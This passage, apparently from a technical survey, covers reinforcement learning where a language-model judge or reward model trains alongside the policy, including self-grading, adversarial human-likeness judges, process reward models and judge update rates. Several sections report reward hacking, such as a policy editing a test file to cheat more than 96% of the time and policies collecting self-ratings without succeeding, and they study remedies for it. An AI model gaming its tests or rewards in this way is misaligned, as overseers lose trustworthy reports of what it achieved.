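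- Open-ended instructions. The model writes eight answers and scores them all, and its scores become the rewards.

The ranking reward is Kendall's $\tau$, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from $-1$ for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. The open-ended tasks form a loop of type (b), and the ranked answers provide the outside correction for its judge. Training omits the open-ended tasks for the first 100 steps so that the model can learn to judge before its verdicts count.

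Training Qwen2.5-7B-Base with URPO modestly raised its score on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o grades open-ended answers, from 41.6 to 44.8. Its mathematics average after training was 35.7. A similar run with a separate, frozen judge trained on the same kinds of rankings reached 42.2 on AlpacaEval and 32.7 on mathematics. URPO also had the higher AlpacaEval score with two other starting models, although its mathematics average with Qwen3-8B was 0.2 points lower. Training collapsed when it started directly from Llama-3.1-8B, so Lu and colleagues had to use a version with extra pre-training on reasoning.

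*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own ratings on tasks that take many steps, such as finding a product in a simulated online shop. The environment reports success or failure at the end, and the model writes a short assessment of its progress before each action. The method, Self-Guide, at first uses these assessments only to guide the next action. After 40 training steps, it starts adding them to the reward as $+0.1$, 0 or $-0.1$. It raises their weight to 1 over the next 10 steps and removes them from the reward between steps 70 and 80.

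The timing made a large difference. With Qwen3-1.7B in the online shop, the success rates were:

| Use of the model's own assessments | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Guidance for actions only | 49.2% |
| Part of the reward from the first step | 39.7% |
| Added later and kept until the end | 53.2% |
| Added later and then removed | 56.3% |

The ratings need supervision partly because they can add up to more than the reward for success. An attempt in the shop can last 15 steps. If success earns 1 and the ratings have full weight, an attempt with only positive ratings earns 1.5 whether it fails after 15 steps or succeeds in five. The environment's verdict can counter the incentive to collect ratings without succeeding only while it has enough influence on the total. Removing the ratings near the end leaves that verdict as the only source of reward.

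Starting with a better judge didn't remove the need to keep training it during the run. Wang and colleagues first taught the 1.7-billion-parameter judge to imitate the assessments of a 32-billion-parameter model. When they used the smaller model's assessments as a reward, training became unstable. They attribute this to the difference between the examples the judge had learned from and the situations the policy reached as it changed.

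### Does the correction carry over?

Much of what people ask of a chat assistant has no answer that a program can check. It would therefore help developers a lot if correcting a judge on mathematics also made it better at grading letters or advice. This could happen because the judge uses the same weights for both tasks, and both require some of the same skills, such as following an argument or noticing an omission.

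URPO's experiments with different mixtures provide the most direct evidence. On RewardBench, which tests judging, random choices would score about 50.

| Tasks in training | Open-ended answers (AlpacaEval) | Mathematics average | Judging (RewardBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 24.7 | 57.2 |
| Checkable and self-graded | not given | not given | 62.4 |
| Ranked and self-graded | 43.1 | 28.6 | 84.7 |
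| Checkable and ranked | 31.4 | 35.0 | 85.2 |
| All three | 44.8 | 35.7 | not given |

Without ranked answers, the judge improved by only 5 points. It gained 12 points on judging reasoning and 11 on ordinary chat, but lost 4 on safety. The self-graded tasks may have caused part of that loss, since this mixture contains them too. With ranked answers in the mixture, the judge scored about 85 with or without checkable tasks. Lu and colleagues conclude that a base model needs preference data before it can judge itself reliably.

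Checkable tasks helped a little once the model also had ranked answers to learn from. The model trained on both scored 1.6 points higher on RewardBench than the separate judge, which had trained only on rankings. Adding checkable tasks to the other two kinds also raised the AlpacaEval score from 43.1 to 44.8.

Judging well did not by itself make a model write well. The model trained on checkable and ranked tasks scored 85.2 as a judge, the figure Lu and colleagues highlight, but its open-ended answers scored 10 points below the untrained model's. The judge comparison omits the model trained on the full mixture, which gave the best answers, so the two headline scores come from different models.

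SPARK's results are more encouraging. Its judging exercises came entirely from tasks with checkable answers, yet its improvement in judging over a model trained with GRPO on answering extended beyond mathematics. On a benchmark for judging answers about images, the overall score rose from 51.5 to 62.7, while the mathematical part rose only from 62.1 to 65.1. On a text benchmark, the overall score rose from 46.1 to 49.3 even though the mathematical part fell slightly. However, these tests have known answers, and they don't show what would happen if a policy trained against the judge on open-ended tasks.

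The starting model may explain some of the difference from URPO. The standard instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has already been trained on human preferences, scores 78.5 on RewardBench without URPO's training. Such a model may need checkable tasks only to improve a skill it already has, whereas a base model would have to learn what people prefer from tasks that contain little information about it.

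A simple geometric model shows why partial carry-over may not be enough. Suppose the judge's error on open-ended tasks lies along one direction in weight space, and let $\rho$ be the cosine between this direction and the closest one that checkable tasks can correct. Removing the part of the error that checkable tasks can correct leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of it, which is 95% for $\rho=0.3$ and 44% for $\rho=0.9$. More rounds don't reduce the remainder, because no label corrects it. In terms of the eigenvalue test, the judge keeps a direction without a restoring force, and a loop that rewards open-ended answers can drift along it while its results in mathematics stay excellent.

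A direct test would train one judge only on checkable tasks and another on human preferences, use each to reward a policy on open-ended tasks, and ask people to compare the answers. None of these studies ran such a test. The URPO model trained without ranked answers comes closest, but Lu and colleagues report only how well it judges, not how well it writes.

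## Judges trained to tell the policy from human examples

A program can't check letters and stories against a reference answer, but people have written many good examples. Loops of type (d) train the judge to tell these examples from the policy's answers, and reward the policy when the judge classifies its answers as human, so nobody has to compare or grade them.

### The ideal judge

Let $D(y)$ be the judge's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the answer $y$. If the judge trains on equal numbers of human and policy answers, a single answer contributes $p_{\mathrm{human}}\log D+p_{\mathrm{policy}}\log(1-D)$ to the GAN objective that it maximises, where the two weights are the probabilities that a human and the policy write it. The derivative with respect to $D$ is $p_{\mathrm{human}}/D-p_{\mathrm{policy}}/(1-D)$, and setting it to zero gives the maximum:

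$$D^*(y)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{human}}(y)}{p_{\mathrm{human}}(y)+p_{\mathrm{policy}}(y)}.$$

Suppose 20% of human answers contain a bulleted list, and the policy's answers differ only in how often they contain one. If the policy's reward is $D$ itself, the ideal judge gives the following scores.

| Policy answers with a list | Score with a list | Score without | Policy's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
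| 60% | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

A policy that starts with lists in 60% of its answers scores higher without them, so they become rarer. At 20% the policy matches the human examples, every answer scores the same, and the training signal vanishes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls the judge uninformative at this point. Losing the signal is harmless if the policy reaches 20% in small steps. But a policy that trains to its optimum against the first judge drops lists altogether. The next judge then gives lists the top score, and the policy puts one in every answer. The pair alternates between the last two rows indefinitely.

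The signal also fails when the two sets of answers don't overlap, because the ideal judge then gives every policy answer a score of zero. A language model assigns some probability to every string, so the sets can't be completely separate, but with long answers they nearly are. If the log-probability of the policy's tokens is on average 0.05 nats higher under the policy than under the distribution of human writing, the difference over 500 tokens is 25 nats, and the ideal judge gives a typical policy answer a score of about $10^{-11}$.

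*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) describes this weakness in the simplest GAN loss and the usual remedy, which is to reward the generator with $\log D$. Judge scores of 0.001 and 0.01 then give rewards that differ by 2.3 instead of 0.009. This helps only if the judge, given two obviously artificial answers, gives the higher score to the one closer to human writing.

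### From imitation to inferred rewards

Researchers in robotics and control used the same game before anyone applied it to chat models. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) set out to train a policy to copy an expert from recorded behaviour alone. The simplest approach, behavioural cloning, fits the policy to the expert's individual actions, as supervised fine-tuning does with tokens. Small errors compound, because each one takes the policy further from the situations in the recordings. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers a reward under which the expert's behaviour is best and then trains a policy on that reward, but this process is slow.

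Ho and Ermon prove that inferring a reward and then training on it amounts to choosing a policy whose distribution over situations and actions is close to the expert's, where the penalty on complicated rewards determines how closeness is measured. A method can therefore skip inferring the reward and reduce the mismatch directly, using a judge to detect it. In a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token, so matching this distribution means matching whole answers. With no penalty, the match would be exact, which Ho and Ermon consider useless for finite data. If each prompt has only one human answer, an exact match would mean memorising that answer.

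This kind of training doesn't produce a reward that can be reused afterward. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) therefore expresses doubt about calling it inverse reinforcement learning. In the list example, once the policy matches the human examples, the judge scores everything 0.5, so it couldn't train a second policy.

Finn and colleagues describe a judge that does keep a reward. It needs the policy's own probability $q(y)$ for each answer, which a language model can compute, and has the form

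$$D(y)=\frac{e^{s(y)}}{e^{s(y)}+q(y)}.$$

The judge learns only the score $s$, and the ideal score is $\log p_{\mathrm{human}}(y)$ for any policy. A policy reward of $\log D-\log(1-D)$ equals $s(y)-\log q(y)$, the learned score plus a bonus for variety. Finn and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning that assumes people choose an answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.

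They suggest that a judge with a fixed target may make training more stable, and the eigenvalue test supports this. The judge's best weights no longer depend on the policy, so the block of $M$ for the judge's response to the policy is zero at the resting point, and the judge and policy can't rotate around it. This assumes that the judge can represent the human distribution exactly. The form is also awkward for models that reason before they answer, because the probability of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. Neither of the next two systems uses this form.

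### Chords for a live melody

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a small Transformer to play chords under a melody without knowing the next note. They first trained it on existing songs, then used reinforcement learning to reward chords that fit the melody and penalize breaking simple rules. During reinforcement learning, the model began to repeat a few safe chords. They added a judge that learned to tell the policy's chord sequences from those in the songs, and gave the policy an extra reward of $-\log(1-D)$.

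During the first 200 policy updates, the judge updated once every five policy updates. After that, it updated only when the extra reward, averaged over the last three policy updates, exceeded 1.0. If every sequence had the same score, that threshold would correspond to $D\approx0.63$, so the judge did not update until it rated the policy's chords more likely real than not. It updated 27 times during the remaining 800 policy updates. Wu and colleagues wanted to avoid a judge so strong that the policy can't raise its reward, and a reward that changes too often for the policy to learn from.

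In the table, harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity is roughly the number of distinct patterns among the chord sequences. The unseen collection contains songs from a source the chord model never trained on.

| Chords | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, unseen collection | Diversity, unseen collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before reinforcement learning | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
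| Without the adversarial reward | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| With the adversarial reward | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The gain in diversity averaged 4.6 on the test songs over three random seeds, well above the standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.5 within each condition, and it was larger when GRPO replaced PPO. The gain in harmony was little more than the variation between seeds. In live sessions, 12 experienced musicians rated the system above an earlier one, ReaLchords, for speed of adaptation and sense of control. That comparison is weaker evidence of the judge's effect, because the new system also trained on more songs and had a bonus for varied output.

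Updating the judge during training didn't remove every loophole. When Wu and colleagues removed the rule penalties, the policy produced invalid sequences, which the judge should have easily distinguished from real songs. Doubling the weight of the adversarial reward lowered harmony to 0.456 without adding diversity.

### A verifier combined with human examples

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, bring the method to language models. Their system, VARL, has a verifier that decides whether an answer is acceptable, usually by running tests, and a judge that compares its features $\phi(y)$ with those of the examples. The reward is the product

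$$R=\mathbf 1[\text{verifier accepts }y]\cdot D(\phi(y),x).$$

With an ideal judge, the average reward is the pass rate times $\tfrac12-\tfrac14\Delta$, where $\Delta$ runs from 0, when the policy's accepted answers match the examples, to 2, when they never overlap. A policy that passes less often can therefore get a higher reward by matching the examples more closely, although Damani and colleagues say that the reward puts correctness first. For example, a policy that passes 50% of the time and matches the examples averages 0.25, while one that passes 80% of the time with $\Delta=1$ averages 0.20.

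They tried it on three tasks:

- **Bug fixing.** Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct repaired short Python programs, with 22,000 human fixes as examples. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as with tests alone. The model trained on tests alone rewrote whole programs, whereas VARL's edits were about as small as human ones.
- **Stories.** Llama-3.1-8B learned from 25,000 popular stories posted on Reddit, and a language model that compared its stories with human ones took the verifier's place. A different model, GPT-5.5, did the final judging, and the win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training without the human-likeness judge did slightly better, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human ones.
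- **Arithmetic with a test file the model can edit.** Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct could solve the puzzle or cheat by changing the test. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60% and the cheating rate ended at about 1%. The examples came from another model, o4-mini.

On the arithmetic task, training on the flawed test alone led to cheating more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. Damani and colleagues explain that the penalty works token by token and misses properties of whole answers. The penalty may simply have been too small relative to the reward. If the starting model cheats 1% of the time, a policy that always cheats can be as close to it as $\log 100\approx4.6$ nats. At their largest penalty weight, 0.01, the penalty for that policy is 0.046, far less than the reward for passing every test.

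The low cheating rate is harder to explain by matching, because about 10% of the examples contain cheating too. If only 1 or 2% of the policy's accepted answers cheat, an ideal judge should score a cheating answer at about 0.86 and an honest one at about 0.48. Those scores would push cheating back up towards 10%. The real judge evidently wasn't ideal, perhaps because the policy cheated in a different way from the examples, or because the judge had stopped updating after it learned to penalise cheating. Damani and colleagues saw an early rise in cheating that soon reversed, and they suggest that the judge had come to treat cheating as a sign that the policy wrote the answer.

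### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Both systems need several devices to keep training stable, and the papers tested only some of them separately.

| Device | Failure it is meant to prevent | Separate test |
|---|---|---|
| VARL: the judge trains alone for 20 steps | Probably, early rewards from an untrained judge | None |
| VARL: the judge sees only policy answers that the verifier accepts | A judge that merely detects wrong answers | None |
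| VARL: half the policy answers for the judge come from a sample of all earlier ones | Cycling, and a judge that forgets old tricks | None |
| VARL: the judge updates only when its accuracy is below 80% | A judge too strong for the policy | None |
| Music: the judge updates only when the policy's extra reward is above 1.0 | A judge too strong for the policy, and a constantly moving reward | None |
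| Music: the judge doesn't see the melody | A judge whose idea of realism fits only familiar melodies | With the melody, diversity fell from 26.6 to 23.5 |
| VARL: the judge sees a summary of each story | Attention to length and formatting | With full stories, reward fell and length oscillated |
| VARL: the two rewards are multiplied | Reward for answers that only one of the two accepts | Adding them allowed cheating in arithmetic but made little difference in bug fixing |

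The test with full stories is the clearest case of cycling in a language model so far. The judge relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training, much as in the two-number model of an opposed pair. Damani and colleagues used the 80% rule in all their experiments, so it didn't prevent the swings. Using summaries prevented them by hiding most of the information about length. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their engineering work reduced instability but didn't eliminate it.

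The sample of earlier answers, or *replay buffer*, may keep the policy from swinging between extremes. In the list example, suppose the policy has just gone from 60% lists to none. A judge trained only on the latest answers gives lists the top score. If half the policy answers in its training data come from the earlier period, the judge gives 0.40 to a list and 0.53 to an answer without one, so the scores don't push the policy to the other extreme.

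However, old answers also delay the judge's response. In the two-number model, the judge would keep raising the penalty for length after the policy's answers had become short enough. If half the judge's input is a running average of past lengths, the circle becomes an outward spiral unless something else damps it. Judge decay is enough to prevent the spiral if its rate is at least the rate at which the average is updated. A buffer is therefore better suited to preventing forgetting than to stopping a rotation, and only a run without the buffer could show which effect matters more in practice.

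The two update rules also differ when the policy's outputs nearly match the human examples. A judge that can't tell them apart is right about half the time, so VARL's rule lets it update at every step. In the music system, the extra reward at a match is $\log2\approx0.69$, which is below the threshold, so the judge stays frozen.

### An opponent that writes subtle errors

A judge can also train against a model that nobody intends to deploy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) does this with a *process reward model*, a judge that checks each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. A generator takes a correct step from a mathematics dataset and rewrites it. The generator earns 1 if the new step is wrong and the judge accepts it, 0 if the judge catches the error, and $-1$ if the step is still correct. The judge earns 1 for a correct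 verdict and $-1$ for an incorrect one. Both start from Llama-3.1-8B and take turns training for five gradient updates each. Half of the judge's examples are correct steps, and the rest come from current and past generators.

The finished judge then helped other models choose among up to five candidates for each step. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best earlier process reward model, but some of their printed averages don't match the scores beside them. Recalculating the averages from the five benchmark scores for each of the four solvers gives a gain of about 2.3 points. Used as the reward for training Gemma-3-12B, the judge raised that model's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark to 86.8%, compared with 83.0% for the earlier reward model and 80.0% for a reward based on final answers.

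This paper tested two of its stabilising devices. Average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 84.7% to 80.4% without a bonus for varied output, and to 78.7% without optimistic steps, which anticipate the next gradient. With neither, it was 77.9%, so their benefits overlap. The paper didn't test the errors from past generators this way. Its convergence proof is less reassuring than these results, because it derives stability from each player's objective being concave in its own strategy. Even with that concavity, strong coupling can drive both players away from the resting point when their interests aren't directly opposed.

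The labels can also be wrong, because an automatic checker assigns them by comparing the wording, numbers and operations of each rewritten step with the reference. If it marks a harmless rewording as an error, the generator earns the full reward when the judge rightly accepts the step, and the judge learns to reject correct work. The judge also missed errors that the generator rarely produces, such as applying a theorem whose conditions don't hold.

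### How far the comparison with images holds

Several differences from image GANs change how this game plays out with language models.

Because the policy learns only from the scores of its sampled answers, a judge can easily discourage a habit that the policy overuses but can't easily teach one that it lacks. If the policy ends a story with a joke 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight samples contain such an ending, and in the other groups the judge has no such ending to reward. This may partly explain why VARL's judge, used without the verifier, preserved small edits but didn't make bug fixes more accurate.

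Starting from a pretrained model partly makes up for this, because the policy's answers already overlap with human ones when training begins. But the judge also starts from a capable language model, and it can add up many small differences over a long text.

A KL penalty and a task reward move the resting point itself. Suppose the policy receives a task reward $r(y)$ plus $\log D-\log(1-D)$, with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. With an ideal judge, the pair comes to rest at

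$$\pi(y)\propto\big(p_{\mathrm{human}}(y)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta}\,e^{r(y)}\big)^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

The music system and VARL's story runs used $\beta=0.001$, and VARL's other runs used no penalty. Their rewards have a different form, but with $\beta$ that small the reference model would barely affect this resting point. The penalty can still matter during training, and Damani and colleagues found that Llama models didn't train stably without it.

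The task reward has a much larger effect. If $\beta=0$, the formula is the solution of ordinary RLHF with human writing in place of the reference model, so the judge acts as a KL penalty towards a distribution known only from samples. If the task reward gives an extra point for lists in the earlier example, their share settles at 40% instead of 20%. The pair has then converged, but the judge can still tell the policy's writing from human writing better than chance.

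### The limit set by the examples

Training the policy to match human examples gives it no reason to surpass them, and may even penalise it for doing so. Suppose people answer a kind of question correctly 50% of the time and the policy 90% of the time. An ideal judge that can recognise correct answers gives them a probability of $0.5/1.4\approx0.36$ of being human-written, and gives wrong answers $0.5/0.6\approx0.83$. It therefore rewards the policy for making more mistakes, because wrong answers are more likely to come from people.

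VARL avoids this limit for whatever its verifier can check, because wrong answers get no reward and never reach the judge. The limit remains for everything else. A story with a better plot than people usually write looks less human to an ideal judge, just as a worse one does. Developers can raise the limit by selecting better examples, as Damani and colleagues did when they kept only the most popular stories. Their policy was still well below that limit, with a win rate of 22%, where a perfect match would give 50%.

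## Choosing how fast the judge moves and what holds it in place

The results so far seem to conflict on how fast a judge should learn. GAN theory suggests that the judge should keep up with the policy. The convergence theorem of Heusel and colleagues assumes that the policy becomes arbitrarily slow relative to the judge, and some resting points are stable only if the judge learns faster than a threshold rate. But in experiments with self-grading models, a slow judge often works better. When Zhu and colleagues reversed some of a model's verdicts before training, a judge that changed with the policy did great damage, while a frozen one did almost none.

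These judges learn from different information, which may explain the conflict. A judge that trains on outside information can benefit from learning quickly, while one that trains only on the policy's output may mostly lose what it had already learned.

### Evidence for a judge that keeps up

As a policy's answers become more similar, broad criteria such as clarity stop distinguishing between them. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) therefore proposes a judge that writes new criteria for every set of answers. A *generator* reads eight answers from the current policy and lists yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5. A frozen language model checks every answer against the list, and an answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

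The generator earns one reward for criteria that separate the answers and another for criteria that agree with outside rankings. If a share $p$ of the answers meets a criterion, that criterion adds $p(1-p)$ to the first reward, an amount that is highest when half the answers pass. Swapping every yes and no leaves this reward unchanged, so it doesn't depend on whether the criteria favor better or worse answers. The second reward does, because it requires the same criteria to put a separate list of already ranked answers in the right order.

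The researchers first trained a generator on answers from the original Qwen3-8B, then trained that policy against the generator. In the next round, they trained the generator further on answers from either the original policy or the new one. Training on the new answers produced the better judge, and further training on the old ones sometimes made it worse. They also trained the new policy further, against either the old generator or the updated one. The updated generator gave larger gains on all four benchmarks of open-ended answers, but it had also received an extra round of training, so the new answers may not account for all of the difference. A fairer control would have been the generator whose extra round used old answers.

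Looking at the policy's current answers has a measurable benefit. Training against DynamicRubric's generator, which sees those answers, raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 38.5% to 67.1%, while training against criteria that a 235-billion-parameter model wrote from the prompts alone raised it to 58.5%. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the two trained policies scored 67.1% and 54.1%, respectively.

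Removing the outside rankings from the generator's training lowered its average accuracy on six preference benchmarks surprisingly little, from 58.1% to 56.9%, whereas removing the reward for separation lowered it to 52.7%. But this test only covered training on answers from one fixed policy, with the model that applied the criteria frozen. Errors of direction that hardly matter in one such stage could still accumulate over many rounds.

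Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, studied a *critic* that writes advice instead of scores. Their method, ECHO, has the policy attempt a task, and an external reward scores the attempt. The critic then writes eight separate comments, and the policy tries again once with each. If the score goes from $s_0$ to $s_1$, the critic earns

$$\ln\frac{1.1-s_0}{1.1-s_1}.$$

An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 is worth 0.29 to the critic, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 is worth only 0.05, so the critic has a reason to look for small flaws in good attempts. Li and colleagues compared this setup with a frozen critic and with ordinary GRPO, which has no critic. They used four environments: a simulated shop, household tasks, science experiments and questions that require searching.

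| Environment | Qwen3-4B, no critic | Frozen critic | Updated critic | Qwen2.5-7B, no critic | Frozen critic | Updated critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 | 83.6 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| ALFWorld | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| SciWorld | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 | 81.2 | 72.2 | 85.6 |
| DeepSearch | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.8 |

Freezing the critic lowered the score in every environment for both models. The average drop was 8.3 points for the smaller model (the paper reports 9.25) and 6.0 for the larger. On the science tasks, using a frozen critic was much worse than using no critic.

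Li and colleagues attribute this to stale advice. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose failures from early, middle and late checkpoints, and the common causes changed during training. In the shop, the frozen critic did well early and fell behind later, which fits their explanation. But a critic frozen from the start has also never learned to give useful advice. Freezing a critic halfway through a run would separate the two effects. The external reward stayed fixed throughout, so ECHO is more direct evidence for updating an adviser under a stable judge than for updating the judge itself.

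### Reasons for keeping the judge fixed

*Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains chemistry models to make predictions from which the original input can be recovered. For example, the policy predicts the products of a reaction from its reactants. A frozen copy of the same model then receives the predicted products, and the reward is the log-probability that copy assigns to the original reactants. A bonus for valid format prevents the policy from simply copying its input.

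They froze the copy to save computation, keep the reward stable and isolate the effect of round-trip training. They left testing a judge that learns alongside the policy to future work, so their results show that a frozen judge can work, but not that it works better than one that learns.

Another reason to freeze the judge in this design is that if both directions trained together on round-trip success alone, they could settle on any reversible code, chemically correct or not. Even with a frozen judge, consistency improved more than accuracy. With the model ChemDFM, the share of reactions that survived the round trip rose from 54.7% to 82.1%, while accuracy in predicting reactions, measured on another dataset, rose from 55.9% to 60.1%.

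An iterative version updates the judge between phases. Once the forward direction has improved, a frozen copy of the improved model judges the reverse direction, and then the roles switch again. When Kong and colleagues used real reaction data for both directions, performance kept improving over four repetitions. It improved less consistently when the model generated its own data for one direction.

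### An exact simulation of different update rates

Sarr (2026) varied the judge's update rate directly in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, a personal blog post about a toy model with no language or prompts. The model's outputs are sequences of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight, so there are only $8^4=4{,}096$ of them. Each has a fixed true quality that is hidden from the judge. The policy and judge are small recurrent networks, and pretraining makes the judge's ranking agree partly with the true one. Enumerating every output gives the policy's average quality and the judge's rank correlation with true quality without sampling error.

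In the baseline, the judge updates on the policy's outputs after every policy update. Sarr ran it with five random seeds. Quality rose in the first round but barely improved after that, and one run stayed well below the rest. By the third round, the policy was producing nearly the same output every time. The judge's average score rose throughout.

| Condition | True quality at the end | Judge's correlation with the truth |
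|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen judge | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| One judge update per ten policy updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| The same, with added correction | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Average of several judges | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Periodic resets of the judge | 1.770 | 0.718 |
| Direct access to the truth during training | 2.214 | 0.993 |

Slower updates alone closed about half the gap between the baseline and the judge with access to the truth. The added correction uses true labels for a random 5% of outputs, about 205. Sarr calls it a toy version of meta-rewarding, but it is closer to adding a few human labels because it comes from outside the loop. In the meta-rewarding experiments, the model itself was the meta-judge.

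The gains are less certain than their reported precision implies. Averaging several judges removed the bad run without raising the usual level, so an ordinary baseline run probably ended near 1.75, and slower updates improved on that by only about 0.16. Sarr also tried updating the judge every 2, 5 and 10 policy updates and reported the best result, and chose the correction setting the same way. Picking the highest of several noisy averages exaggerates an improvement, so the extra 0.065 from the correction could easily be noise.

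### Why the source of information may decide the best speed

The agreeing two-number model suggests an explanation. Both numbers now stand for quality, with the truth at 1. The judge starts at 0.8, the policy starts at 0, and the policy moves towards the judge at rate 1. If the judge moves towards the policy at rate $b$, both end at $0.8/(1+b)$, which is about 0.73, 0.40 and 0.07 for judge rates of 0.1, 1 and 10. The judge starts with information that the policy lacks, and a fast judge loses most of it before the policy can use it.

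Outside labels change the result. Suppose the judge learns at a total rate $k$, with 10% of that rate directed towards the truth and 90% towards the policy. In one unit of time, the policy would close about 63% of its gap to a fixed judge.

| Judge's total rate | Policy's final quality, no outside labels | With 10% outside labels, after 10 units | With 10% outside labels, after 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|
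| 0 (frozen) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.99 |

With outside labels, every moving judge eventually reaches the truth, and a faster one gets there sooner. But the fast judge first follows the untrained policy downwards, so a slow or frozen judge does better in a short run. Two experiments with the same share of outside labels could therefore reach opposite conclusions because one ran longer. However fast the judge learns, the remaining error in this example shrinks in the long run by no more than about 10% per unit of time, because the policy and the share of outside labels limit the rate.

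This hypothesis fits much of the evidence but has not been proved for language models. Updating the judge helped in DynamicRubric, ECHO and Cooper, all of which have outside rankings, scores or checks. It did harm in Zhu and colleagues' stress test, where the model had only its own verdicts.

Some results don't match the two-number model, in which a frozen judge ends best when there are no outside labels. Sarr's frozen judge barely beat the baseline, and Sarr suggests that freezing stops the judge from adapting in ways the policy may need. A changing judge might also push the policy out of a poor local solution, which the two-number model can't represent. In experiments with real language models, Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the current policy gave a more useful update than votes from the frozen initial model. Shi and colleagues improved a reward model by training it on the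 policy's progress, without new outside labels. Both results suggest that a policy's own output can carry useful information for a while.

### Averaged weights, ensembles and resets

Developers can slow a judge down by scoring answers with a moving average of its weights, as *Co-rewarding* does with its slow teacher. Averaging suits a judge that tends to agree with the policy, because it preserves the judge's starting information for longer.

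In an opposed pair, the same delay can cause instability. Take the two-number model of a judge that penalises length, with decay $\gamma$, and let the policy respond to an average that follows the judge at rate $\kappa$. The eigenvalues then satisfy

$$\lambda(\lambda+\gamma)(\lambda+\kappa)+\kappa=0,$$

and all have negative real parts only if $\gamma(\gamma+\kappa)>1$. Without the average, any positive decay is enough in continuous time. With an average that follows at rate 0.1, the decay must exceed about 0.95. At rate 10, a decay of 0.1 is enough. A judge that learns to tell the policy from human examples should therefore use its latest weights, or an average that follows them closely.

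An ensemble cancels errors that differ between judges. If several judges all move towards the same policy at the same rate, their average follows the same equation as a single judge that starts at their average. The ensemble therefore reduces the effect of an unlucky start but loses its information as fast as a single judge, which matches Sarr's result with ensembles of three or five judges. Taking the lowest score, as Coste and colleagues did with fixed reward models, also makes the policy more cautious where the judges disagree, but it can't reveal an error that they all share.

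Resetting the judge can recover information the original judge had, but can't add to it. In the two-number model with equal rates, the first round ends at a quality of 0.40. If the judge is then reset to 0.8 before each round and the policy keeps its progress, the next two rounds end at 0.60 and 0.70, approaching 0.8. In Sarr's simulation, resets every three or five rounds helped some runs explore again and destabilised others. If the judge has learned from outside labels, those labels should be kept and used to retrain it after a reset, or what it learned from them will be lost.

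### Separate or shared weights

When the model and the judge share weights, practice in one role can improve the other, as it did in SPARK and V1, but developers can't separately set how fast the judge learns.

A simple compromise is to start the judge as a copy of the policy, freeze it during each training phase and refresh it between phases, as Kong and colleagues' iterative method does. Between phases, developers can compare the new judge with the old one on a fixed set of outside labels and reject the new one if it is worse.

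Separate copies don't have to take much more memory. In DynamicRubric, the policy, generator and checking model come from the same model family, and the training system loads their weights in turn. Compared with training on a simple rule-based reward, policy training needed the same minimum number of GPUs but used three times as many GPU-hours. Training with a separate 70-billion-parameter reward model needed at least 1.5 times as many GPUs as the rule-based reward and used 2.4 times as many GPU-hours.

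Even with separate weights, the ratio of learning rates is a poor measure of relative speed, because the number of updates and the size of the gradients also matter. DynamicRubric's generator has a learning rate five times the policy's, but the two train in alternating phases. ECHO uses the same rate for both. A more useful measure is how much the judge's scores for a fixed set of answers change while the policy moves by a given KL divergence.

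### A fixed or moving reference for the policy

The reference model in the KL penalty can also stay fixed or move. Zhang and Ba's stability condition for a moving reference is $\alpha\beta\lambda_F<1+\eta$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\beta$ the penalty weight, $\lambda_F$ the curvature and $\eta$ the averaging weight. A fixed reference corresponds to $\eta=1$, which gives a limit of 2. With $\eta=0.99$ the limit is 1.99, so moving the reference hardly makes this condition stricter.

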